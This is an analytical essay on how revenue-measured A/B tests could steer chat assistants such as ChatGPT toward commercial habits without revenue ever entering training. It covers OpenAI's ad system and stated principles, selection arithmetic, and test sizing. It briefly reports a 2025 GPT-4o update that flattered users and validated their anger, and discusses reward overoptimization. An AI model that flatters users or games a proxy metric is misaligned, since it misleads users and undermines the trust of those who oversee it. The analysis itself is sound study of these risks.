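# Revenue-measured A/B tests as hidden selection pressure on chat models

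## How ads, answers and version tests fit together in a chat assistant

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, has shown ads to some of its users since February 2026. The *answering model* is the language model that writes the replies, together with its system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI puts before every conversation. The *ad system* decides whether to show an ad beside a reply, which ad to show, and at what price. OpenAI keeps the two separate, so advertisers can't pay to insert a sentence into an answer. Ad revenue can still influence the answers more slowly, through OpenAI's choice of which answering model to release.

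Suppose a company has two candidate models, A and B. Engineers trained both to give helpful answers, revenue played no part in the training, and neither model ever has an ad in its input. B happens to end more of its answers with an offer to continue. For example, after helping someone plan a camping weekend, it offers to compare tents. The company gives each model to a separate group of one million randomly chosen free users. After two weeks, A's users have brought in 4.00 cents each in advertising and B's users 4.12 cents, while satisfaction ratings are level. The company releases B because it brought in more revenue, and hundreds of millions of people start getting more of these offers. Nobody asked for a more commercial assistant, and revenue affected the outcome only through the final choice between the two models.

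*Selection pressure* is the tendency of a company's release decisions to favour versions of a chat model with a given trait, whether or not anyone wants that trait.

### How a company trains, tests and releases an answering model

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. At that stage it can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Engineers then fine-tune it by training it further on sample conversations that contain the kind of replies they want, which makes such replies more likely.

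People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the best one, so the company collects comparisons as well as samples. A person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better of two replies to the same message. Engineers use those marks to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any reply a score, r. In the standard set-up, the probability that a judge prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

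In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the answering model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, so the algorithm maximizes the average of r − β·log(p/p₀). Here r is the reward model's score, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the fine-tuned model give to the reply, and β controls how large the penalty is. Companies vary the recipe, but a goal enters this stage of training through the reward. Someone worried about ads would therefore look first for ad clicks among the comparisons or a revenue term in r, but the camping case has neither.

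Training leaves a company with several candidate versions of its assistant. A *version* here is anything that could replace part of the live assistant: new weights, a reworded system prompt, a different training recipe, a feature, or a routing rule that sends some messages to a smaller model. Lab tests give only a rough idea of how well users will like a version, so companies run *A/B tests*, in which they randomly assign each user to one of two versions and compare the outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in outcomes comes from either the versions or chance.

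Chance matters a good deal when a test measures ad revenue, because few users click. Suppose advertisers in the camping case pay $3 a click and nobody clicks twice. Average revenue of four cents per user then means that one user in 75 brings in $3 and the rest bring in nothing. With a million users on each side, chance alone typically moves the gap between the two averages by about 0.05 cents (one standard error). The measured gap of 0.12 cents is about two and a half times as large, and most analysts would accept it as real. With only 100,000 users on each side, the standard error would be about 0.15 cents, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A company therefore needs a very large audience, which the big assistants have, to choose versions by small differences in ad revenue.

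A *launch rule* turns test results into a decision. It may be a written formula, such as releasing the version with the higher revenue per user unless the share of people who return the next week falls by more than half a percent. The return rate in that rule is a *guardrail metric*, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set margin. A launch rule may also be just a habit, such as a product manager checking a dashboard and picking the version with more metrics in green. In both cases, the rule gives the process a goal in addition to the reward. The company in the camping case would have had no reason to prefer B if it had ranked versions by satisfaction alone, because A and B would have tied.

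OpenAI runs tests of this kind. In 2025 it bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests and feature management, for $1.1 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO*. OpenAI wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that the platform had already played a central role in how it shipped products. Raji, Statsig's founder, took over technical leadership of ChatGPT. The purchase is good evidence that testing is routine at OpenAI, but it doesn't show which measure takes priority when the company chooses between two versions of the answering model. Some of the testing doesn't involve answers. An advertising executive told Digiday, for *A closer look at OpenAI's ads manager*, that A/B testing was in place on the tool businesses use to buy ads, where a test changes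 what advertisers see but doesn't affect the assistant's replies.

### One exchange, from question to ad

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the ad system in a post of 21 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* retells one of their examples, in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. This conversation is a useful example for tracing how the system works.

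Whether this person can see an ad depends on the account and the subject of the conversation. According to OpenAI's user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI shows no ads in Temporary Chats or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can also switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and fewer tools. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as personal health and politics.

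The answering model writes its reply about shoes from the conversation so far. By default it has no access to the ad. To discuss the ad, the user must press "Ask ChatGPT", which passes that one ad to the model. OpenAI also states that clicking, hiding or reporting an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user, which would prevent ads from influencing replies that way.

Meanwhile, a second language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, helps select the ad. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes it as a custom model that interprets what a user wants across several turns. For the Yosemite conversation, it might write a search query such as "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the trip with the shoes. The ad system retrieves ads that fit the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best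 in an auction. It may also return nothing, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

The orchestrator uses the conversation, the user's general location and language, the text of the ad and its landing page, and hints from the advertiser about where the ad might fit. For users who leave personalization on, it can also use past chats, memory and earlier behaviour toward ads. For example, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, said in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that a person who talked about hiking in Yosemite might see a discount on hiking shoes days later, during a conversation about a work email.

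The advertisers' edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted, second-price". In the textbook form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one shoe company bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins and pays 2.0/0.8, or $2.50 a click. Awan confirmed that a high bid can lose to an ad that OpenAI judges more relevant.

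The ad then appears below the reply with a label. OpenAI is also testing a multi-image ad that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture. In *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, an outside researcher captured traffic from the phones of consenting users and found that ads arrived in the same data stream as the model's text, while the model was still responding. One account got six different ads in six conversations, each matched to the topic, including an ad for a Great Wall tour in a chat about Beijing tours. The shared stream shows how the ads were delivered, but it does not show that the answering model had them in its input.

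Advertisers on ChatGPT at first paid by the view, and media buyers heard prices of about $60 per thousand views, according to a Digiday report cited in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. In May 2026 OpenAI added payment by the click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and it now recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also have the system aim for sales or sign-ups, but those on click billing still pay for clicks. A tracking pixel on the advertiser's site reports what visitors do after they arrive.

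Within one exchange, the model's answer helps determine which ad appears, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the ad affects the answer. OpenAI lists the current chat thread, "including personalized model responses", among the signals for personalized ads. The ad system also uses the user's next message, which is partly a response to what the model wrote. Changing how a model writes will therefore change which ads appear beside its replies, or how many, and how much revenue they bring in, even with no information about advertising in the model's input. An A/B test that records revenue would detect that difference.

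Newer formats may make it harder to separate ads from answers. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. After clicking an ad, a user can chat with an agent that answers from material the brand supplies. The agent's replies are advertising, and OpenAI's promises about "ChatGPT's answers" presumably do not cover them.

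### What OpenAI has promised, and which decisions the promises cover

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026, weeks before the first ad. Four commitments apply to the model that writes the answers, and the table gives their wording from the autumn 2026 user FAQ.

| Promise | Decisions it covers | What it settles about the metrics for choosing versions |
|---|---|---|
| "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers" | What the model writes in an exchange; read broadly, every decision that shapes answers | Names no metric |
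| "Ads run on separate systems from our chat model" | How engineers build and run the software | Names no metric; separate systems can supply figures to the same test report |
| "We don't optimize for time spent" | Any decision that would aim at longer use | Excludes one metric, and leaves open return visits, number of messages, ad clicks and revenue |
| "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue" | Any decision in which these conflict | Gives an order of priority, without measures or margins |

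The promise of independent answers is the hardest to interpret. The narrow reading is that individual advertisers and their ads don't affect answers, so a shoe company's money does not alter what ChatGPT writes about shoes. The broad reading covers the whole advertising business, and a company would break the promise by releasing model B for its ad revenue. OpenAI's accompanying explanation favours the narrow reading, since it mentions separate systems and says advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses. Two other statements favour the broad reading. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the February launch announcement, says that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you". OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, refers to advertising rather than "ads" and says, "Advertising does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides."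 A reader could fairly take either sentence to exclude choosing models by ad revenue. But neither mentions the choice between versions, and "most helpful" has to be defined as something measurable before it can decide a test.

The commitment on time spent has hardly changed since January, when it read "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The February announcement has a paragraph under the same heading, "Long-term value", but it contains neither this commitment nor the one about trust and revenue. The announcement refers back to the January principles, and both sentences are in the FAQ, so the omission looks like an editing choice rather than a withdrawal of either commitment. The promise is weak because advertisers pay OpenAI for views and clicks, which are only loosely connected with time spent. A version could shorten the average conversation and still earn more if it brought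 people more quickly to a point where they wanted to buy something. Awan's assurance to AdExchanger that OpenAI does not use ads to keep people on the platform longer is about the purpose of the ads, which is a separate issue.

Of OpenAI's commitments, putting trust above revenue comes closest to a launch rule. *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (Stellar Moments, 2026), a third party's summary of an episode of OpenAI's own podcast, reports that Awan ranked user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue. According to the summary, when any team proposes a change, the first question is whether it fits this order. Awan gave the example of an ad so apt that the buyer wonders whether the phone's microphone is on. Such an ad is useful to the user but damages trust, so it is unacceptable under OpenAI's order. Later that year, in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers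 Come Third*, Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, gave a similar order that left out revenue and said the principles still shape every product decision.

If OpenAI applies the ordering to new models as well as to ad features, it is a real constraint, because a version that earned more but visibly damaged trust would lose. But versions can tie on the higher measures. In the camping case, satisfaction was level. If trust was level too, B would win under the ordering, because advertisers and the company both did better with it. Even at the bottom of the list, revenue can still determine the result whenever the measures above it fail to separate the versions, and how often that happens depends on how sensitive those measures are. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in March 2026 and strong results in August, and both times cited the results as grounds for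 expanding ads. It did not say in those announcements what the metrics were or how large a fall they could have detected.

OpenAI's prospectus might settle some of this, because a company going public in the United States has to describe its material risks and usually reports the measures it uses to run the business. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), so the text was not public. In September an OpenAI executive cited the filing as her reason for declining to discuss the company's ad revenue goal.

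None of these documents (OpenAI's announcements and help pages, press accounts of its ad system, and interviews with the people in charge of it) shows OpenAI choosing an answering model by ad revenue, and none rules it out. The claim that ad revenue affects which ChatGPT models reach the public is so far an inference from the incentive and from a gap in the wording. OpenAI could close most of that gap with one sentence about its launch rules, but users cannot close it themselves. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* repeats a critic's point that people without access to the training data and fine-tuning cannot audit whether someone has tweaked the answers to favour a product. Selection through A/B tests would be even harder to audit, because even a person with the training data would also need the test results and the reasons for each release.

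### Other companies

Rival companies' best-known statements about ads in their assistants concern where the ads appear and what data they use. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google insisted in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, which leaves open the possibility of adding them later. Microsoft has placed ads in its Bing chatbot, now Copilot, since 2023. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalize the posts and ads in its other apps, so a conversation can earn money even if no ad appears in it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which is much closer to the answer than anything OpenAI describes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called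 paid ranking of that general kind "catastrophic". Anthropic, which makes Claude, used its 2026 Super Bowl advertising to mock the idea of ads in AI chats.

These commitments concern where ads will appear and what information will be used to select them, so a company could keep all of them and still choose its next model by revenue per user.

### The size of the business

On 31 August 2026, less than 200 days after ads launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Ads were available in more than 40 countries, and campaigns in which advertisers pay for clicks or other outcomes had become the majority. Search Engine Journal reported that the number of advertisers had passed 100,000 by late November. The $1 billion figure was still the latest for revenue at that point.

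This is a modest sum for OpenAI. The company was taking in $2 billion a month in March, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the August figure for ads equals about 4% of the March pace. Free and Go users make up the vast majority of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Divided among all of ChatGPT's weekly users, $1 billion comes to about a dollar per user per year, or two cents a week, which is the level assumed in the camping case. A 3% gain on that amount across the whole audience is worth about $30 million a year, easily enough to interest a product team.

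Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business* cites an Axios report that OpenAI's internal targets for ad revenue are far larger, at $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The research firm eMarketer expects the company to fall roughly 90% short, though its estimate covers only the United States. A source told CNBC that OpenAI expects ads to stay below half of its revenue in the long run, and Awan has argued that this mix of income keeps ads from becoming the sole incentive. That argument is reasonable for the company as a whole but weaker for a team whose own target is ad revenue.

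Advertisers are not yet convinced. Of 30 large brands that shared results with the analytics firm Adthena between July and September, 52% struggled to recover what they spent. In a working paper covering 102 sites, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad in the United States generated $0.89 in sales, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. With today's audience, $100 billion in ad revenue would mean about $100 per user. OpenAI can raise its current revenue per user without changing the answering model, by matching ads better, charging more for them and showing more per reply. Revenue would also rise if conversations turned more often to things people can buy, and the answering model affects how often they do.

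## How choosing among versions optimizes a model that was never trained on revenue

A company that keeps releasing whichever version earned more will end up with a more commercial assistant if three things are true. The versions must differ in some trait, such as how often a reply ends with an offer to compare products. Versions with more of the trait must earn more on average. Later versions must inherit some of the trait from the winner. In the camping case, model B made more offers than A and earned 3% more, so the trait varied and correlated with revenue. Inheritance determines whether releasing B still matters a year later, when the company has replaced it.

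These are the same conditions that natural selection requires, and none of them involves the training reward. Variation can come from random differences between training runs, a new batch of sample conversations or a reworded system prompt, and the launch rule then favors the versions that earn more revenue.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a toy version of this situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one experiment, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point on the current turn and raises it by a full point on the next. The training algorithm counted only the current turn, so learners trained on their own learned not to cooperate, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the lowest-scoring fifth of the learners with copies from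 the top fifth. Learners in large populations then often ended up cooperating, even though the scoring rules hadn't changed.

More frequent copying and larger populations both strengthened the effect. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests change faster and further. The learners were tiny (one adjustable number in the game) and the copies were exact, so these results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot. They show that a loop of testing and copying can produce behaviour that the training reward alone would not.

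### What later versions inherit

A new model inherits most directly from the released one when engineers copy its weights and continue training. The released model's habits then persist until further training changes them. Starting from a fresh base model removes this form of inheritance, but the old model can still influence the new one in several other ways.

A company can fine-tune a new model on conversations that users had with the old one. If B wrote the replies in those logs, the new model learns from B's offers and from the messages of users who accepted an offer and started asking about tents. Fine-tuning a fresh base model on the same logs also reintroduces the habit of making offers.

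OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless trait that spread partly in this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other replies to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without the Nerdy prompt, and engineers reused model-written replies as fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

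OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It had also started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed directly, and the post doesn't separate the two effects. The trait came from a training reward rather than a launch test, so the case is evidence only about inheritance. The trait was also easy to detect, because "goblin" is a rare word that employees noticed and could count. An offer to compare tents looks like ordinary helpfulness, so nobody would have a reason to search the training data for it.

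System prompts are text, so they carry over to the next model without any training. If a sentence such as "suggest a useful next step" wins a test, engineers can add it to the next model's system prompt, though a fresh base model may respond to it differently. Features built around the model, such as buttons that suggest a follow-up question, carry over even more completely.

Training recipes carry over too, because engineers can apply them to a fresh base model. A recipe includes the mix of sample conversations, the weights on different reward signals, the training algorithm and, in practice, the guidelines for annotators, who mark the better of two replies. Suppose B's success persuades managers that a good answer ends by offering a next step, and they write this into the guidelines. Annotators then prefer such answers, the reward model learns the preference, and ordinary training produces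 more offers, even though nobody added a revenue term to the training reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta changed their training algorithm after an A/B test on engagement and their annotation guidelines after a version failed.

Starting from a new base model therefore removes habits that existed only in the old weights, along with any close fit between a prompt and the model engineers tuned it for. To remove the remaining habits, a company would also have to change its data, prompts, recipes and guidelines.

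### How far one round moves a trait

Suppose engineers build n versions, test them all and release the one with the highest measured revenue. If the differences between versions follow a normal distribution, the expected effect on any other trait is a product of three numbers:

expected shift per round = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × (reliability of the measurement) × (correlation of trait and metric)

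The shift is measured in standard deviations of the trait across the candidate versions. Animal breeders use much the same formula to predict how choosing cows for milk yield will change another characteristic, and they call that change a correlated response. The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, a general account of selection in biology.

If candidates' scores on the measured metric are normally distributed, the winner is expected to score 0.56 standard deviations above the average candidate when there are two versions, 1.03 when there are four and 1.54 when there are ten. Each added candidate raises this figure by less than the one before. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on anonymous replies. For 27 candidates the figure is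 about 2.0, less than twice the value for four. Meta's variants competed for votes, not revenue. The leaderboard also didn't guarantee that a listed model matched the one the public could use, so a variant could win there without being released or used to build later models.

Reliability is the correlation between measured and true lift, where lift is a version's gain on the metric. Measured lift is true lift plus noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard result for this case, which is that the real share of a measured lead is, on average, the variance of true lift divided by the variance of measured lift. Reliability is the square root of that share. At a reliability of 0.7, the share is 0.49, so about half of the winner's measured lead is luck. Measured lifts are more spread out than true ones by a factor of 1/0.7, so a lead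 of 1.03 measured standard deviations is worth 1.03 × 0.49/0.7, or 0.72 standard deviations of true lift.

If a trait's correlation with true lift is 0.3, choosing among four versions shifts the trait by an expected 1.03 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.216 standard deviations a round. If every winner passes on the whole shift, and engineers create as much new variation around it as before, the expected total after 12 rounds is 2.6 standard deviations. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

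In the camping example, the trait could be the share of replies that end with an offer. If the versions averaged 10% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, each round would add about 0.4 points, which probably nobody would notice. After 12 rounds, roughly 15% of replies would end with an offer.

### Selection and chance

The trait would also move if revenue played no part, because a company that picked one of its four versions at random each time would still inherit that version's behavior. Random steps partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 12 random picks, the trait would typically have moved √12, or about 3.5, standard deviations in either direction, which is more than the 2.6 expected from selection.

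The effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of rounds, t, while the effect of chance grows with √t, so selection eventually overtakes chance. The two are equal when 0.216 × t = √t, or t = (1/0.216)², which is about 21 rounds. The table uses the same illustrative inputs and gives values in standard deviations of the trait.

| Rounds | Expected shift from selection | Typical scatter from chance | Probability that the trait has risen |
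|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 59% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 12 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 77% |
| 21 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 84% |
| 52 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 94% |

The last row probably overstates the shift, because a share of replies can't exceed 100%, and engineers would run out of new variation or users would start to complain.

Big model launches are too rare for much of this selection to accumulate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in about a year. At that pace, 21 rounds would take more than four years, while weekly tests of system prompts or features would take about five months. Counting launches also misses some selection, because OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately before combining them into one candidate. OpenAI doesn't specify whether live users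 take part in those earlier tests.

Frequent tests of prompts are less reliable because prompts usually differ less than models do. Suppose the versions in a weekly prompt test differ only a fifth as much in revenue, while the audience stays the same. The noise also stays the same, so reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.19, and the crossing point moves from 21 rounds to about 280, or more than five years. The company would need 25 times as many users in each test to restore the reliability of 0.7. Frequent tests of small changes therefore select strongly only when a company has a huge audience.

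Inheritance matters just as much. If each version keeps only 80% of its predecessor's departure from the starting point, the expected shift from selection levels off at about 1.1 standard deviations. The scatter from chance levels off at about 1.7, so the shift never exceeds it. With these inputs, the shift can eventually exceed the scatter only if each version keeps more than about 91% of its predecessor's departure.

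Revenue moves much faster than any one trait. Its correlation with itself is 1, so it gains 0.72 standard deviations a round, and its expected gain exceeds the random scatter after about two rounds. A company could see a clear gain in revenue long before anyone could identify what had changed in the replies. A rise in commercial offers over a dozen launches of one assistant would be weak evidence of selection, because the expected shift of 2.6 standard deviations is smaller than the scatter of 3.5. A dozen launches at each of ten independent companies would be more informative, because averaging would cut the scatter to 1.1 and leave the expected shift unchanged. Within a single company, the log of launch decisions would be more direct evidence than the replies.

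### Choosing the best of n as a form of optimization

Engineers already use selection as a substitute for training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n replies to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that this raises the average reward, even though the model's weights never change. A launch decision applies the same kind of selection to whole versions of a model, with revenue as the score.

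Researchers measure how far such a procedure departs from random choice by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. If all possible candidates are ranked from 0 to 1, a random pick is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n picks has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence for best-of-n is the average logarithm of that density, ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats.

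*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. The true value is lower when the same candidate can come up more than once. For example, if a model has only two possible replies, each equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even with a thousand samples. The paper also showed that the chosen reply beats a fresh random one with probability at most n/(n+1), which is 80% for n = 4. For launches, the 0.64-nat bound limits how far revenue can tilt the choice among candidates, but not how differently the winner writes from the model it replaces, which depends on what engineers built.

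Choosing the best of four achieves close to the largest gain possible for that small departure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that when rewards are normally distributed, no method with divergence K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. For 0.64 nats the limit is 1.13, and the best of four achieves 1.03. They tested the wider theory by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Optimizing a language model's replies behaved much like using noisy comparisons to choose among normal draws, which is also how this section's formula treats a launch.

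Aouad and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, optimizing harder for the reward brings no further gain without more comparison data. Launch tests have a similar limit, because dividing a fixed audience among more versions makes each measurement less reliable.

Divergences add up across independent rounds, so choosing one of four candidates 12 times has a combined bound of 7.6 nats. A single choice would need about 5,600 candidates to reach the same bound, while the company in the example builds only 48 across all 12 rounds. Most of the selection power comes from starting each round with the previous round's winner.

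Reinforcement learning on revenue would be even more powerful. It would score individual replies and adjust the weights after each batch, so it could reach behaviour that no engineer had thought to put into a candidate. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of n under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also diverged far more for the same improvement, so they advise against using divergence to compare the two methods.

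A launch test has one practical advantage over training on revenue, because averaging revenue over a million users can reveal an effect that would be hard to learn reply by reply. In the camping case, only one user in 75 brought in any money, so revenue would be a very poor score for a single reply.

### Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They treated one reward model as the true judge, trained other models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The true score rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the true score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the imitation. Reinforcement learning produced the same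 rise and fall, with a somewhat higher peak.

Noise alone can't explain the fall. If an imitation were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher imitation score would always bring a higher true score, though the gain would be smaller than the imitation score suggested. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, and the four-version example showed it when half of the winner's lead was luck. A fall requires something more, such as a relationship that holds for ordinary replies but not for extreme ones. For example, people may welcome an offer after a long answer about camping but resent one after every message, even if revenue per user is still rising.

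A launch test is harder to exploit than a reward model in one respect. It measures new behaviour from real users each time, so engineers can't take advantage of the errors in a fixed imitation of human judgments. But two weeks of revenue is still a proxy for the assistant's value over years. If users lose trust slowly, the test ends before the loss shows up in revenue.

OpenAI has already misread a live test in this way, though the test measured whether users liked the model rather than revenue. In April 2025, a GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them and validated their doubts and anger.

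### Whether a test can detect a small gain in revenue

A common rule for sizing an A/B test is that each group needs 16 × variance / effect² users, where the effect is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Revenue is an awkward metric because it varies so much. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages and found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the mean. To detect a 1% lift in a metric this variable, a company needs 16 × 10²/0.01², or 16 million users in each group. Lewis and Rao report that an informative advertising experiment can easily take more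 than 10 million person-weeks.

Their figures are for customers' purchases from advertisers, not what a chat company earns from its users. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is nevertheless close in the camping case, where the standard deviation is 34 cents, or 8.6 times the mean of four cents. By the same rule, detecting the 3% gap between A and B takes about 1.3 million users per group, slightly more than the company had. Users who never see an ad count as zeros, which increases the number of users needed.

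For an assistant with roughly a billion weekly users, like ChatGPT, 16 million users per version is 1.6% of the audience, so a test of four versions would take 6.4%. OpenAI has enough users for such a test, although it described its 2025 A/B tests of new models as involving "a small number" of users. A rival with 20 million users could not measure a 1% lift by this standard.

But a rule that picks the higher number selects for revenue even when the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose the standard deviation of revenue is ten times its mean, each version gets one million users, and the true revenues of the versions differ by about 1%. The standard error of each average is then also 1%, so the noise is as large as the true differences and the reliability is 1/√2, or 0.71, as in the worked example. Yet by the sizing rule this test is 16 times too small, and it would detect a true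 1% difference only about one time in nine. An analyst could correctly report no significant difference in revenue, and a manager who then picked the version with the higher figure would still be selecting for revenue, at about 71% of the strength it would have with noise-free measurements.

Requiring revenue differences to be statistically significant before they can influence a launch would remove much of this effect. But the company could unintentionally get around this rule by choosing versions based on a metric that predicts revenue and varies less, such as the number of ads each user sees. If that metric's standard deviation is only twice its mean, detecting a 1% lift takes 640,000 users per group instead of 16 million.

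### How a small weight on revenue can decide a launch

Few companies would choose a model on revenue alone. A launch rule might instead score each version as 95% satisfaction and 5% revenue, both on a common scale. If versions vary equally on the two measures, and the measures are unrelated, the total score has a correlation of only 0.05 with revenue. Selection for a commercial trait would then be about a twentieth as strong as in the worked example, and its effect would take thousands of rounds to exceed that of chance.

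A metric's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the candidates differ on it, so revenue has more influence when the candidates score nearly the same on satisfaction. If their measured satisfaction varies only a tenth as much as their revenue, the correlation between total score and revenue rises to 0.47. If the candidates tie on satisfaction, the correlation is 1, and revenue's 5% weight has the same effect as a weight of 100%.

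Versions that reach a live test are likely to be nearly tied on the measures the company checked, because companies screen them first. OpenAI puts a candidate through offline evaluations, expert testing and safety checks before any A/B test. Screening removes the versions that are clearly worse for users, but there is no reason to expect the remaining versions to bring in similar revenue if nobody screened for it.

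Satisfaction ratings are noisy, so two equally good versions rarely get identical scores, and under a strict formula the random difference in a heavily weighted metric could outweigh a difference in revenue. Companies often avoid this by treating differences within some margin as ties. That is statistically sensible, but the choice then depends on the next metric on the list. OpenAI's ordering, with user trust first and revenue last, would work this way if the company applied it to models.

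A guardrail metric has a similar gap. Under the rule that favours revenue unless the share of returning users falls by more than half a percent, a version that loses 0.4% of them can still win. If each test compares the new version only with the one before it, 12 such releases would all pass, and the company would lose nearly 5% of its returning users in total.

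## How a version can earn more by steering conversations toward topics that carry ads

Model B in the camping case earned 3% more per user than model A, although neither model ever had an ad in its input. The ad system was the same for both groups, so the difference had to come from the conversations. When advertisers pay by the click, the revenue from one user in a week is a product of five factors:

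revenue = turns × ad-eligible share × filled share × clicks per ad × price per click

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A turn is *ad-eligible* if the ad system may show an ad next to it, and the filled share is the fraction of ad-eligible turns that get an ad.

Suppose a user has 40 turns a week and 20% of them are eligible for ads. The ad system fills half of the eligible turns, users click 1% of the ads, and each click brings in $3. That makes eight eligible turns, four ads, 0.04 clicks and $0.12 a week. A version that raises the eligible share to 22% earns $0.132, or 10% more. If it also adds two turns a week, it earns about $0.139, or about 15% more than the original.

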